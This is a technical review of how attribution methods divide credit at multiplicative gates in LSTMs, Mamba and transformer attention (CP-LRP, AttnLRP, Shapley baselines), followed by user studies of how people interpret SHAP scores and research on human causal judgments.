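In another experiment, Arras and colleagues used a simple game in which signal-take-all fails. An agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the moneybag, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. An LSTM learned to predict the reward from a record of the agent's moves and pickups.

Suppose the agent picks up the moneybag and then three coins, and receives a reward of 3. In an idealised network, the moneybag opens a gate and each coin sends a signal of 1 through it.

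| | Moneybag | Each coin |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Equal-split | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 3 | 1 |

The trained LSTM worked in much the same way. It stored whether the agent had the moneybag, and having it opened the input gate of a memory cell that counted coins. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance, because its effect passed through the gate. The equal-split and proportional rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although a little relevance remained in the memory cell. In a second game, coins collected without the moneybag got no relevance, which is correct because they earned nothing.

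Once the agent has the moneybag, each coin is worth 1. The signal-take-all rule gives the coins exactly this score, while the equal-split rule understates it by half. But a reader who saw the signal-take-all scores might wrongly conclude that the agent could skip the moneybag and still be rewarded for the coins.

Mistakes like this could also affect an agent's training. *RUDDER* is meant to help agents learn from delayed rewards by redistributing the final reward to the earlier steps that contributed to it. If the moneybag scores zero, the agent gets no immediate reward for fetching it and still has to discover that later coins depend on it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward never changes which strategies are best, so the likely effect is slower learning. Arras and colleagues did not train an agent on these scores, so we don't know how much slower it would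 be.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred a method that avoids relevance rules here. The network predicts the final reward after every step, and each step gets credit for the change in the prediction. Picking up the moneybag would then get credit for the value of the coins that the agent could expect to collect with it. This credit is a marginal contribution in a single order, the order in which the steps happened, whereas the Shapley value averages marginal contributions over all orders.

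### What the gate had stored

The two experiments also used different networks. Arras and colleagues used a standard LSTM for arithmetic, but a simplified one without forget or output gates for the moneybag task. In the simplified network, the signal came only from the current input, and the input gate responded only to what the memory cells had stored earlier. An earlier event therefore had little way to change how much a later coin counted except through the gate. Once the network had learned the game, signal-take-all was almost certain to miss the moneybag.

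A standard LSTM might have carried the same information in its signals, as the film-review network apparently did with negation, but Arras and colleagues did not test one on the game. They also show only two example games, without averages over many, so the result is best read as showing that this failure can happen, not how often it happens in ordinary LSTMs.

The simplified network also falls outside the Taylor argument. Its signal, like its gate, comes from a sigmoid, so their product is never zero and the expansion has no zero point to start from. Arras and colleagues say that such a network needs a different rule.

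The better rule in each experiment depended on what the network had stored in its gate. In the one-cell arithmetic networks, the signal had to carry the numbers, so a comparison that held the gate fixed recovered their values. In the game, the moneybag opened the gate, so only a comparison with a closed gate could give the moneybag any credit. Calling a component a "gate" therefore doesn't justify either rule. A researcher can change an input, rerun the network and see whether the gate's value changes. If it does, signal-take-all will hide part of that input's effect.

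### Gates in later networks

Researchers have applied both rules to newer designs. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) still describes signal-take-all as widely adopted and uses it for a recurrent unit similar to an LSTM. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects it for a gated layer in a model of brain scans, on the grounds that both factors contribute, and divides relevance between them according to their absolute sizes. Arras, Puri and colleagues explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that the same choice between signal-take-all and equal-split arises in transformers.

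In Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, the equal split did better. Each block of a Mamba network multiplies the output of a memory component by a gate computed from the current input. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) compared the two rules on a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of masking parts of the input, where higher is better. The equal-split rule scored 1.978 on film reviews and 4.715 on photographs, against 1.577 and 3.592 for the rule that gives the gate no credit. The film reviews come from the same collection that Arras and colleagues used, but the ranking of the two rules is reversed.

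Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the improvement to the equal split staying closer to the direction of the network's gradient. The kind of gate may also matter, since Mamba's gate can take values outside the range 0 to 1 and so can carry more information about the input than a sigmoid gate. Inside the memory component, the researchers treat the parameters that control what the network keeps or discards as constants, which gives those parameters no relevance. Their method therefore uses both rules in a single block.

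## Attention: dividing credit between selecting a token and what it carries

In a transformer, the attention weights are the gates, and the model computes them for each text. Suppose a language model reads the duty list "Kitchen: Mary. Garden: John. Kitchen:" and continues with "Mary". An attention head at the last position gives most of its weight to the earlier "Mary" and passes on information from that token. The result depends on both which token the head selects and what information that token carries, and researchers disagree about how much credit the selection should get.

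### How a head computes its output

A head works with three kinds of vector, which it computes by multiplying the model's representations of tokens by learned matrices. The position where the model is about to predict a word supplies a query. Every token that the head can draw on supplies a key and a value. To get a token's match score, the head multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The softmax function then turns the match scores $s_i$ into weights $p_i$, and the output is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

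$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

The list of weights is called the attention pattern. In the rota, the query might encode that the current entry is for the kitchen, and the key of "Mary" might encode that this name came after the word "Kitchen".

To keep the arithmetic simple, we consider only the two names and replace each value vector with the amount it would add to the logit of "Mary", the number from which the model computes that word's probability. The first name carries 10 and the second carries 0. If their match scores are 2.2 and 0, the pattern is (0.9, 0.1) and the output is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

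### One head, four baselines

The two players are selection, meaning the pattern, and content, meaning the values. Absent content counts as zero. For absent selection, an even pattern of (0.5, 0.5) is a natural choice, because the head would produce it if the match scores were equal. Content alone then gives 5, and selection alone gives nothing. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{selection}} = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(9 - 5) = 2, \qquad \phi_{\text{content}} = \tfrac12(5 - 0) + \tfrac12(9 - 0) = 7.$$

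Other baseline patterns give other splits of the same 9.

| Baseline pattern | Output from content alone | Selection's score | Content's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Zero (0, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reversed (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Actual (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The zero pattern leads to the equal-split rule, but no head can produce it, since softmax weights are positive and sum to one. This matters most when the tokens carry the same thing. If both names carried 10, the output would be 10 for any pattern the head could produce, yet selection would get 5 in credit with the zero pattern as the baseline. It would get no credit with any of the other three baselines.

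The head would produce the reversed pattern if the last word of the rota were "Garden" instead of "Kitchen". Someone who wants to know why the model answered "Mary" and not "John" would probably use that reversed pattern as the baseline, which gives selection almost half the credit. If the baseline is the actual pattern, selection necessarily gets no credit, just as the slider got none when its baseline was its actual setting.

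### Holding the pattern constant

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) holds the attention pattern constant, a method now known as CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. The method was meant to fix a problem with gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. These products sum to the output in a linear layer but generally not in an attention head, because a token can affect the output through the pattern as well as through its value.

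In the rota, the values already account for the whole 9. The output's sensitivity to the first match score is 0.9, and multiplying this by the match score of 2.2 gives about 2. The query and the key each get this amount because the match score is their product. This brings the total credit to about 13 rather than 9. Ali and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that the discrepancy depends on twice the covariance between the match scores and what the tokens carry. Some heads can therefore get too much credit and others too little.

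With the pattern held constant, the head becomes a linear layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each token's share of the head's relevance $R$ is then its share of the weighted sum:

$$R_i = \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_j p_j v_j}\,R.$$

"Mary" gets a credit of 9, and "John" and the query each get 0. This is the signal-take-all rule applied to attention, so Ali and colleagues cite the earlier work on LSTMs in support.

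On two trained transformers, the paper's method gave scores that summed to the model's output, apart from small discrepancies. Scores from gradient times input did not, and for a model that recognises handwritten digits, their sums tended to fall as the output rose.

The evidence that freezing the pattern identifies the right words is weaker. In one test, the researchers started with a blank sentence, restored its words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct class, with higher scores being better. Layer normalisation divides each vector by the spread of its entries, and the researchers also tried a separate change that treats this spread as a constant.

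| Method | Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Frozen pattern only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. Freezing the attention pattern helped more in a second test, where the researchers removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. On SST-2, adding frozen patterns to the normalisation rule reduced the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

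*Playing the Network Backward* reports a clearer benefit for images. With frozen attention patterns, scores for a vision transformer reached 0.711 on a measure of how well they locate the relevant part of a picture, compared with 0.624 when the full gradient passed through attention. The paper describes the frozen-pattern scores as explaining the network conditioned on the attention pattern it produced.

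That is often what people want to know. Ali and colleagues used their scores to see which names influenced a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the result most strongly towards positive. The question here is what each name contributes, and freezing the attention patterns is a reasonable way to answer it.

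They are less suitable for someone who plans to edit the prompt. The final "Kitchen" in the rota gets no credit through this head's query, even though it determines which name the head selects, much as the moneybag determined whether coins counted. Replacing "Kitchen" with "Garden" would reverse the pattern and reduce the output from 9 to 1. In a full model, "Kitchen" may still get some credit because other heads can pass it to the last position as content.

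### Halving the product

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that freezing the softmax does not settle how to explain it. Their method, of the same name, applies the equal-split rule to the products of attention weights and values. They derive this rule both from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero and from a Taylor expansion.

The pattern's half then passes back through the softmax. If $R_{p_i}$ is the relevance of weight $p_i$, its match score gets

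$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Bigl(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_j R_{p_j}\Bigr).$$

AttnLRP splits this credit equally between the query and the key. Queries and keys therefore have scores too, so researchers can look for the neurons that influence selection. This is one practical advantage over CP-LRP.

The softmax rule passes on only part of the relevance it receives. When every match score is zero, softmax still gives each token an equal weight, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this default as a constant term that absorbs some of the relevance. They report that most earlier attempts to conserve total relevance through softmax can cause severe numerical instability.

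The next table applies the three methods to the rota.

| Method | Values | Query | Key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| CP-LRP | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Under AttnLRP, the softmax absorbs about 3.5 of the pattern's 4.5 in credit, leaving about 1 for the query and key. An even pattern would account for 2.5 of the 4.5, leaving 2 for the head's selection, which is also the selection's Shapley value against an even pattern. The query and key get less than 2 because the rule uses the slope of the softmax at the actual pattern, where the curve has already begun to flatten.

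The query and key get even less credit when the head selects more decisively. If the pattern were (0.99, 0.01), with match scores of about 4.6 and 0, the query and key would together get about 0.23, even though selection would add 4.9 to the output instead of 4. A reader who sees low scores for the query and key could therefore conclude that a very selective head hardly selects at all.

The softmax rule also assigns different credit when the same amount is added to every match score, even though this doesn't change the output. Only the gaps between match scores affect the pattern, so scores of 5 and 2.8 give the same pattern as 2.2 and 0. With 2.2 and 0, the match score for "Mary" gets a credit of about 1 and the one for "John" gets 0. With 5 and 2.8, they get about 2.25 and −1.26. The total is the same, but "John" now seems to count against the answer.

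### How AttnLRP performed

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in all of Achtibat and colleagues' main tests. For Llama 2, they replaced words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, while CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85. They also had two other models answer questions about a passage and checked whether the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. For Mixtral 8x7b, it was in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP, and for Flan-T5-XL, in 94% and 91%.

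The large gap for Mixtral is weak evidence about attention, because Mixtral also uses a softmax to weight several subnetworks, called experts, and has multiplicative gates in its feed-forward layers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these extra components, which Flan-T5-XL mostly lacks.

On a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06 when both used the same rule to reduce noise in the linear layers. Without that rule, CP-LRP scored 2.53, so how the linear layers were treated mattered far more than how attention was. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching parts of the image on and off, scored 4.71. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) matched AttnLRP's score on another vision test with a version that skips the softmax. For images, at least, sending relevance back to queries and keys seems to have little effect on which patches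 rank highest.

Like CP-LRP, AttnLRP treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant and gives it no credit, so it doesn't split credit equally in every product either. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with a Taylor expansion around zero, whereas their rule for attention uses an expansion around the actual input.

### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

You et al. criticise AttnLRP because it halves the credit at each multiplication, so the split depends on the order of multiplication, as their example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 shows. An attention head without a softmax also multiplies three things: the query, the key and the value. If it combines the query and key first, the value gets half the credit and the other two get a quarter each. If it combines the key and value first, the query gets half. Some attention variants leave out the softmax and can multiply in either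 order without changing the output.

You and colleagues built both versions with the same weights and tested them on small images of handwritten digits. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, although the networks compute the same function. Their correlations with leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects. A method can therefore give consistent scores for equivalent networks and still poorly predict the effect of removing an input.

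In a standard head, the softmax fixes the order, because the head must compute the attention pattern before it can multiply the values. With this order, the value's share is always half, but that share comes from the order itself and doesn't measure how much the value matters.

You and colleagues compared the two rules on standard attention by using BERT, a transformer that processes text in both directions, to classify film reviews. They also ranked words by their leave-one-out effects. The removal columns summarise the model's output as they removed words. The output should be low when the most relevant words are removed first and high when the least relevant are.

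| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| IMDb, AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| IMDb, CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
| IMDb, leave-one-out | 1 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

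On the short SST sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out effects much better than AttnLRP does. AttnLRP is better at finding the words whose removal does the most damage, while CP-LRP is better at finding those whose removal does little. On IMDb, the two methods correlate almost equally with leave-one-out effects, and CP-LRP does slightly better in the removal tests.

You et al. also switched from one rule to the other layer by layer. Freezing the pattern improved agreement with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be the better choice in early ones. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, which is plausible given how it treats a decisive head. But CP-LRP also gives the values the half of the credit that AttnLRP assigns to the pattern, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

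Leave-one-out effects are also a questionable standard for this purpose. If a long review contains several words of praise, removing one may change little while the others remain, as with the inputs of an OR-gate. This may be why the leave-one-out ranking did so much worse than either rule on IMDb. You et al. acknowledge that hiding a word can also produce text unlike the training data.

Removing a token removes both its key and its value, so the resulting change in output doesn't show how to divide credit between selection and content. In the rota, hiding "Mary" lowers the output by 9. Hiding "John" raises it by 1, because all the weight then goes to "Mary". CP-LRP's scores of 9 and 0 are close to these effects, but neither set of numbers measures what would happen if the head had selected the other name.

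### Finding the subject of a verb

Methods can also be judged against grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", so a good method should give a high score to "keys" and not to "cabinet". In 2025, Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 real sentences of this kind. For each one that a model completed correctly, they explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. The table shows the percentage of these sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

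| Model | Frozen pattern | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| BERT large | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 88.5 |

AttnLRP does better than the frozen-pattern rule on BERT and Llama 3, but worse on GPT-2. The ranking is the same when measured by the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject. ALTI-Logit, another method that holds the pattern constant, does best on GPT-2, with 86.7% on the small model and 88.5% on the large one, but scores only 61.4% on the larger Llama model.

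Arras and colleagues can't yet explain the reversal, since most components of these models are similar. The Llama results may partly reflect the multiplicative gates in its feed-forward layers, because AttnLRP halves those products as well. But BERT and GPT-2 have no such gates, and the best rule still differs between them. The order of normalisation doesn't explain the pattern either. BERT normalises its vectors after the attention step and GPT-2 does so before it, but Llama also normalises before attention and gives the same ranking as BERT.

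The test counts only the subject as correct, although a model may also need the word "to" in "keys to the cabinet" to work out that "cabinet" is not the subject. A method that gave "to" some credit for guiding the selection could therefore score lower. AttnLRP's success on BERT and Llama shows that it finds the source of the information, but this test can't show whether it gives selection the right amount of credit.

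### Separate weights for queries, keys and values

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the split adjustable. It traces credit back through the query, the key and the value separately, with three weights that sum to one. If the value has all the weight, the attention pattern is in effect frozen. Giving the value half the weight and the query and key a quarter each comes close to AttnLRP's split. The method treats the two factors of a gate in the feed-forward layers the same way.

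Jantsch and colleagues varied the weight on content, meaning the values in attention and the signals in the feed-forward gates, using sentences that test a model's factual knowledge. A content weight of 50% to 70% worked best for scoring the words of the prompt, and about 20% worked best for scoring attention heads and neurons. A likely reason is that many components affect the answer mainly by influencing what other components select, while a word in the prompt often matters because of the information it supplies. The best weight therefore depends on what is being scored, even when the model and the data stay the same. They use 50% throughout their main experiments as a compromise.

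They also compared their scores with activation patching on the task where a model has to supply the right name. Across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is close to random. These results are good evidence that the method finds the important heads. However, the main comparisons with other methods leave out CP-LRP and AttnLRP, so they don't show whether adjustable weights improve on either.

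Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, separate the same three routes for very small changes. If $\delta$ stands for a small change, and we absorb the constant in the match score into the query $q$, the change in a head's output is

$$\delta y = \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,\delta v_i}_{\text{value transport}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i (v_i - y)(\delta q \cdot k_i)}_{\text{query gating}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i (v_i - y)(q \cdot \delta k_i)}_{\text{key gating}}.$$

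Value transport is the effect of changing what the tokens carry while the attention pattern stays fixed. Query gating and key gating are the effects of changing the pattern through the query or the keys. Both gating effects contain the factor $v_i - y$, the difference between what a token carries and the head's current output. In the rota, raising the match score of "Mary" by 0.1 adds about 0.09 to the output, but it would add nothing if both names carried 10.

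The three terms add up without any rule for sharing credit, because the joint effect of two tiny changes is negligible. With larger changes, it is no longer negligible. In the rota, measured against an even pattern, the joint effect is 4 of the 9, and the Shapley value splits it equally.

Do and Thai use their formula to study whether a small difference between two representations grows or shrinks in a layer. In some directions, the difference would shrink if the attention pattern stayed fixed but grows when the pattern can change, so freezing the pattern can lead to the wrong prediction. They confirmed this in four transformer architectures by making small changes to the representations and running the models. The routes' contributions to the output add up, but their separate effects on the size of the difference generally don't, because the contributions can reinforce or oppose each other.

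### Scoring pairs of features

A single score for the query and another for the key still don't explain why the two matched. Each vector may combine many features, such as "a person comes next" or "this is a place name". If the query is a sum of features $q_a$ and the key is a sum of features $k_b$, then

$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b q_a \cdot k_b.$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so we can report the pairs without dividing any of them.

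Suppose the text so far suggests that either a person or a place comes next, and the query has one feature for each. One of the tokens is "Washington", whose key also has a person feature and a place feature. In one head, the pair of person features adds 2 to the match score, and the pair of place features adds another 2. In a second head, the query's person feature matches the key's place feature, and the query's place feature matches the key's person feature, with each pair again adding 2.

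Both heads give "Washington" a match score of 4, and the equal-split rule gives each of the four features a score of 1 in both. But if the text suggested only a person, the first head would favour "Mary" and the second would favour "Paris". This difference shows up in the pair scores but not in the individual scores. You et al. cite a more general result, that scores for individual features can't faithfully explain polynomial functions when the inputs are correlated.

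Pair scores account for the match score but not for the token's final weight. With a match score of 4, "Washington" gets about 98% of the weight if its only rival scores 0, and half if the rival also scores 4. To explain a selection, we therefore have to compare the selected token's pairs with those of its rivals. There can be many pairs to compare, since 50 active features in the query and 50 in each key make 2,500 pairs per token.

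## What people conclude from the scores

Several groups of researchers have studied what people conclude from Shapley scores by watching them work with the scores. Most of these groups used models that may have contained gates, but they didn't examine the gates separately. The few that did use gates asked people to divide the credit, which is a different task from predicting what a model will do.

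### Three reasons to want an explanation

Kumar and colleagues start from Selbst and Barocas's list of reasons people want explanations of automated decisions. Some people feel they are owed an explanation as a matter of dignity. Others want to know how to get a different result, or want to debate whether the model's rules are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley scores are not naturally suited to any of these aims.

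Research in the social sciences finds that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley scores have this form, since they explain the difference between the output and a baseline. But when the baseline is an average, it may be an outcome that never happens. If a lender approves 30% of applicants, the scores for a refused applicant explain why the output was 0 rather than 0.3, even though the only possible outputs are 0 (refused) and 1 (approved).

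People also select some contrasts and ignore others, while a Shapley value averages over all the sets a player could join. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an example they trace to the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings if it has either of two mutations and the temperature is in a certain range. If asked why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, Lipton would cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. On this view, the temperature is still the better answer even if we know which mutation the beetle had.

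Kumar and colleagues give no numbers for the example, but we can treat it as a gate that requires both the temperature and at least one mutation.

| Beetle | Baseline | Temperature | First mutation | Second mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations | None of the three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First mutation only | None of the three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First mutation only | Same mutation, wrong temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
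| First mutation only | Right temperature, no mutation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The temperature gets most of the credit when both mutations are present, as Lipton would want, but only ties with the mutation when there is just one. A baseline that matches the reader's contrast fixes this, so Shapley scores can give a contrastive explanation if whoever computes them knows which contrast the reader has in mind. In the last two rows, though, only one thing differs from the baseline, so we would get the same answer without computing a Shapley value.

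The second aim is to decide what to change. Scores can mislead here, as Kumar and colleagues' curve showed, because a feature can have a positive score at a point where any increase in it lowers the output. Choosing a desirable baseline, such as a successful applicant, doesn't fully fix this, because the score is an average of marginal contributions, and only one of them is the effect of giving a refused applicant that one characteristic of the successful applicant.

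When a model contains a gate, Shapley scores may not show whether changing one input would change the outcome. Suppose a lender requires both a steady job and a deposit, and the applicant has neither. Compared with someone who has both, each missing item scores −1/2, but getting only one of them would still leave the applicant without a loan. If the lender required only one of the two, the scores would be the same, and getting either would be enough.

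Kumar and colleagues say that people mostly use Shapley scores for the third aim, deciding whether a model is acceptable. No standard procedure exists for turning the scores into a statement about how the model behaves, so developers rely on their own interpretation. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a corporate data science team, in which managers immediately judged a model useful because some of its most important features matched their business intuitions. A data scientist explained the counterintuitive features by saying that models use complicated mathematics to find things people may not know, so it is hard to see what list of features would have counted against the model.

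Data scientists have more specific questions, such as whether a column contains errors or whether the model relies on a spurious correlation. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley scores might lead someone to investigate these questions, but doubt that the scores answer them directly. The scores would still be useful if people did investigate.

### Planted errors and rearranged charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists follow up. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a census dataset, a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input and so needs no separate explanation.

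The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. Three noticed that two columns both recorded education. On average, people found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong.

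In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, 97 saw SHAP charts and 100 saw charts of the additive model. For about half of each group, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others and were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions. Only 18% of all participants gave the model a low rating for deployment.

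The SHAP users read their charts less accurately and less confidently than the other group, and reported more mental effort. Kaur and colleagues did not test gates or interactions, and all the faults they planted were in the data. The SHAP users also had a model that was harder to explain. It was a set of boosted decision trees, which can contain interactions, whereas each curve in the additive model depends on one input, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from interactions rather than SHAP's charts. The excessive trust appeared with both tools, so it isn't peculiar to Shapley values.

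### Judging a prediction and predicting the model

A bank employee who checks fraud alerts has the different task of deciding whether the model is right about a particular case. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested a simplified version of this task. In the study, 102 students were shown ten people whom a model had classified as high earners and asked which classifications were correct. They first saw each person's details and the model's confidence, then the same case with SHAP scores added. Their accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points.

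In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions of school mathematics results based on 13 inputs instead of five. The scores again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they affected what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the scores mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't.

Both models were random forests, which can contain interactions, but Weerts and colleagues did not test the interactions separately. Their result is also weak evidence that people misread the scores, because someone could understand a model perfectly and still not know whether a particular person earns more than $50,000.

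*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) comes closer to testing what people understand about a model. It compares SHAP with LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to the behaviour around one input. Fifteen of the 22 SHAP users correctly predicted the label of a new case, but the paper reports that SHAP users often failed to predict the model's behaviour and struggled to find the threshold at which a feature's value began to raise the probability. We would expect trouble with thresholds, because a score describes one value of the feature and a threshold depends on many. The study compared two tools, so it doesn't show whether gates are harder to predict than sums.

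However, Weerts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind significantly improved people's predictions of what a model would do. The scores can evidently help with some models and some questions.

### When people divide the credit themselves

The strongest evidence in favour of Shapley values comes from the developers of SHAP, who tested gates. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a decision tree for the risk of a disease. The average risk was 20, and a person with both a fever and a cough had a risk of 80. Participants divided the increase of 60 between the two symptoms as they saw fit, and the most common answer was an equal split.

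The numbers fit an AND-gate in which the risk is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and each symptom occurs in half the population. Learning about the fever then raises the expected risk from 20 to 40 if the fever is considered first, and from 40 to 80 if it is considered second. The average increase is 30, half the total increase of 60.

The tree checks for fever before cough. A rival method, Saabas, uses only that order, so it gives the cough more credit. Lundberg and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, object that all the inputs to an AND function play an equal role, so a method shouldn't favour those further down the tree. They asked 33 people to divide credit for AND, OR, XOR (one symptom but not both) and sums, and the Shapley values matched the consensus in all twelve cases. For the AND tree, a few participants agreed with Saabas, and a somewhat larger group gave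 more credit to the fever because the tree checks it first.

This is a good argument for symmetry, and it is more convincing because the participants were recruited online and had no machine-learning expertise. But the samples were small, and asking people to divide an increase suggests that the shares should add up to it. The participants also knew the rule before they divided the credit, whereas someone reading a SHAP chart usually has the shares and has to guess the rule.

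In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used a sickness score that was 5 with either a fever or a cough, but only 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. When 30 people were asked to assign credit to the symptoms, their most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or another rival method.

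If this patient's cough went away, the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5. A reader who saw only the scores of +1 and +1 would expect it to fall. The participants knew the rule, so they could have predicted the rise and still considered one point each a fair division.

The same study asked 52 people about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group earned $1 for each correct answer by its best member, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Two dollars seems a reasonable payment to the second man, who would have earned $4 on his own, but the group would still have earned $5 without him.

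These experiments therefore show whether people find the split fair. To find out whether it helps them predict the model's output, researchers would have to show people only the scores, perhaps one half for each of two inputs, and ask what would happen if one input were removed. Because AND and OR produce the same scores, nobody could reliably predict the result for both gates from the scores alone. The experiment would still show which gate people assume and how confident they are.

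### When both causes are necessary but one is rarer

People don't always treat two necessary causes alike. A forest fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, but we usually say that the match caused it. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) studied this preference in *Normality and actual causal strength*, using short stories. In some, an outcome needed both of two events, and in others, either one was enough.

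In one story, Billy and Suzy both walk into a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off when two people are in the room, and in others when at least one is. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. Billy was supposed to be there in some versions and was breaking a rule in others. A second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events. The researchers recruited 480 people for each experiment and excluded those who got factual questions about the story wrong, which left 426 responses in the first and 370 in the second.

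| | Event breaks a rule | Event follows the rule | Event is unlikely | Event is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events needed | 5.61 | 3.37 | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| One event enough | 3.25 | 4.18 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

An abnormal event seems more of a cause when both events are necessary and less of one when either is enough. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured this pattern in more detail in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. In their scenario, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the first is green and the second is blue. They varied the chance of each colour in steps from 10% to 100% and asked 999 people how far they agreed that the green ball caused the win. Agreement rose as green became rarer and fell as blue became rarer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged only 0.27 when every ball in the first box was green. Another 1,013 people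 judged a version in which either colour wins, and they gave the green ball lower ratings when green was rarer.

Icard and colleagues explain the reversal by supposing that people imagine the event either absent or present, and more often imagine whichever is normal. If they imagine it absent, they consider whether it was necessary. If they imagine it present, they consider whether it would have been sufficient. If green has probability $p$ and blue has probability $q$, the green ball's causal strength is

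$$\kappa_{\text{AND}} = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot q = 1 - p(1-q), \qquad \kappa_{\text{OR}} = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot 1 = p.$$

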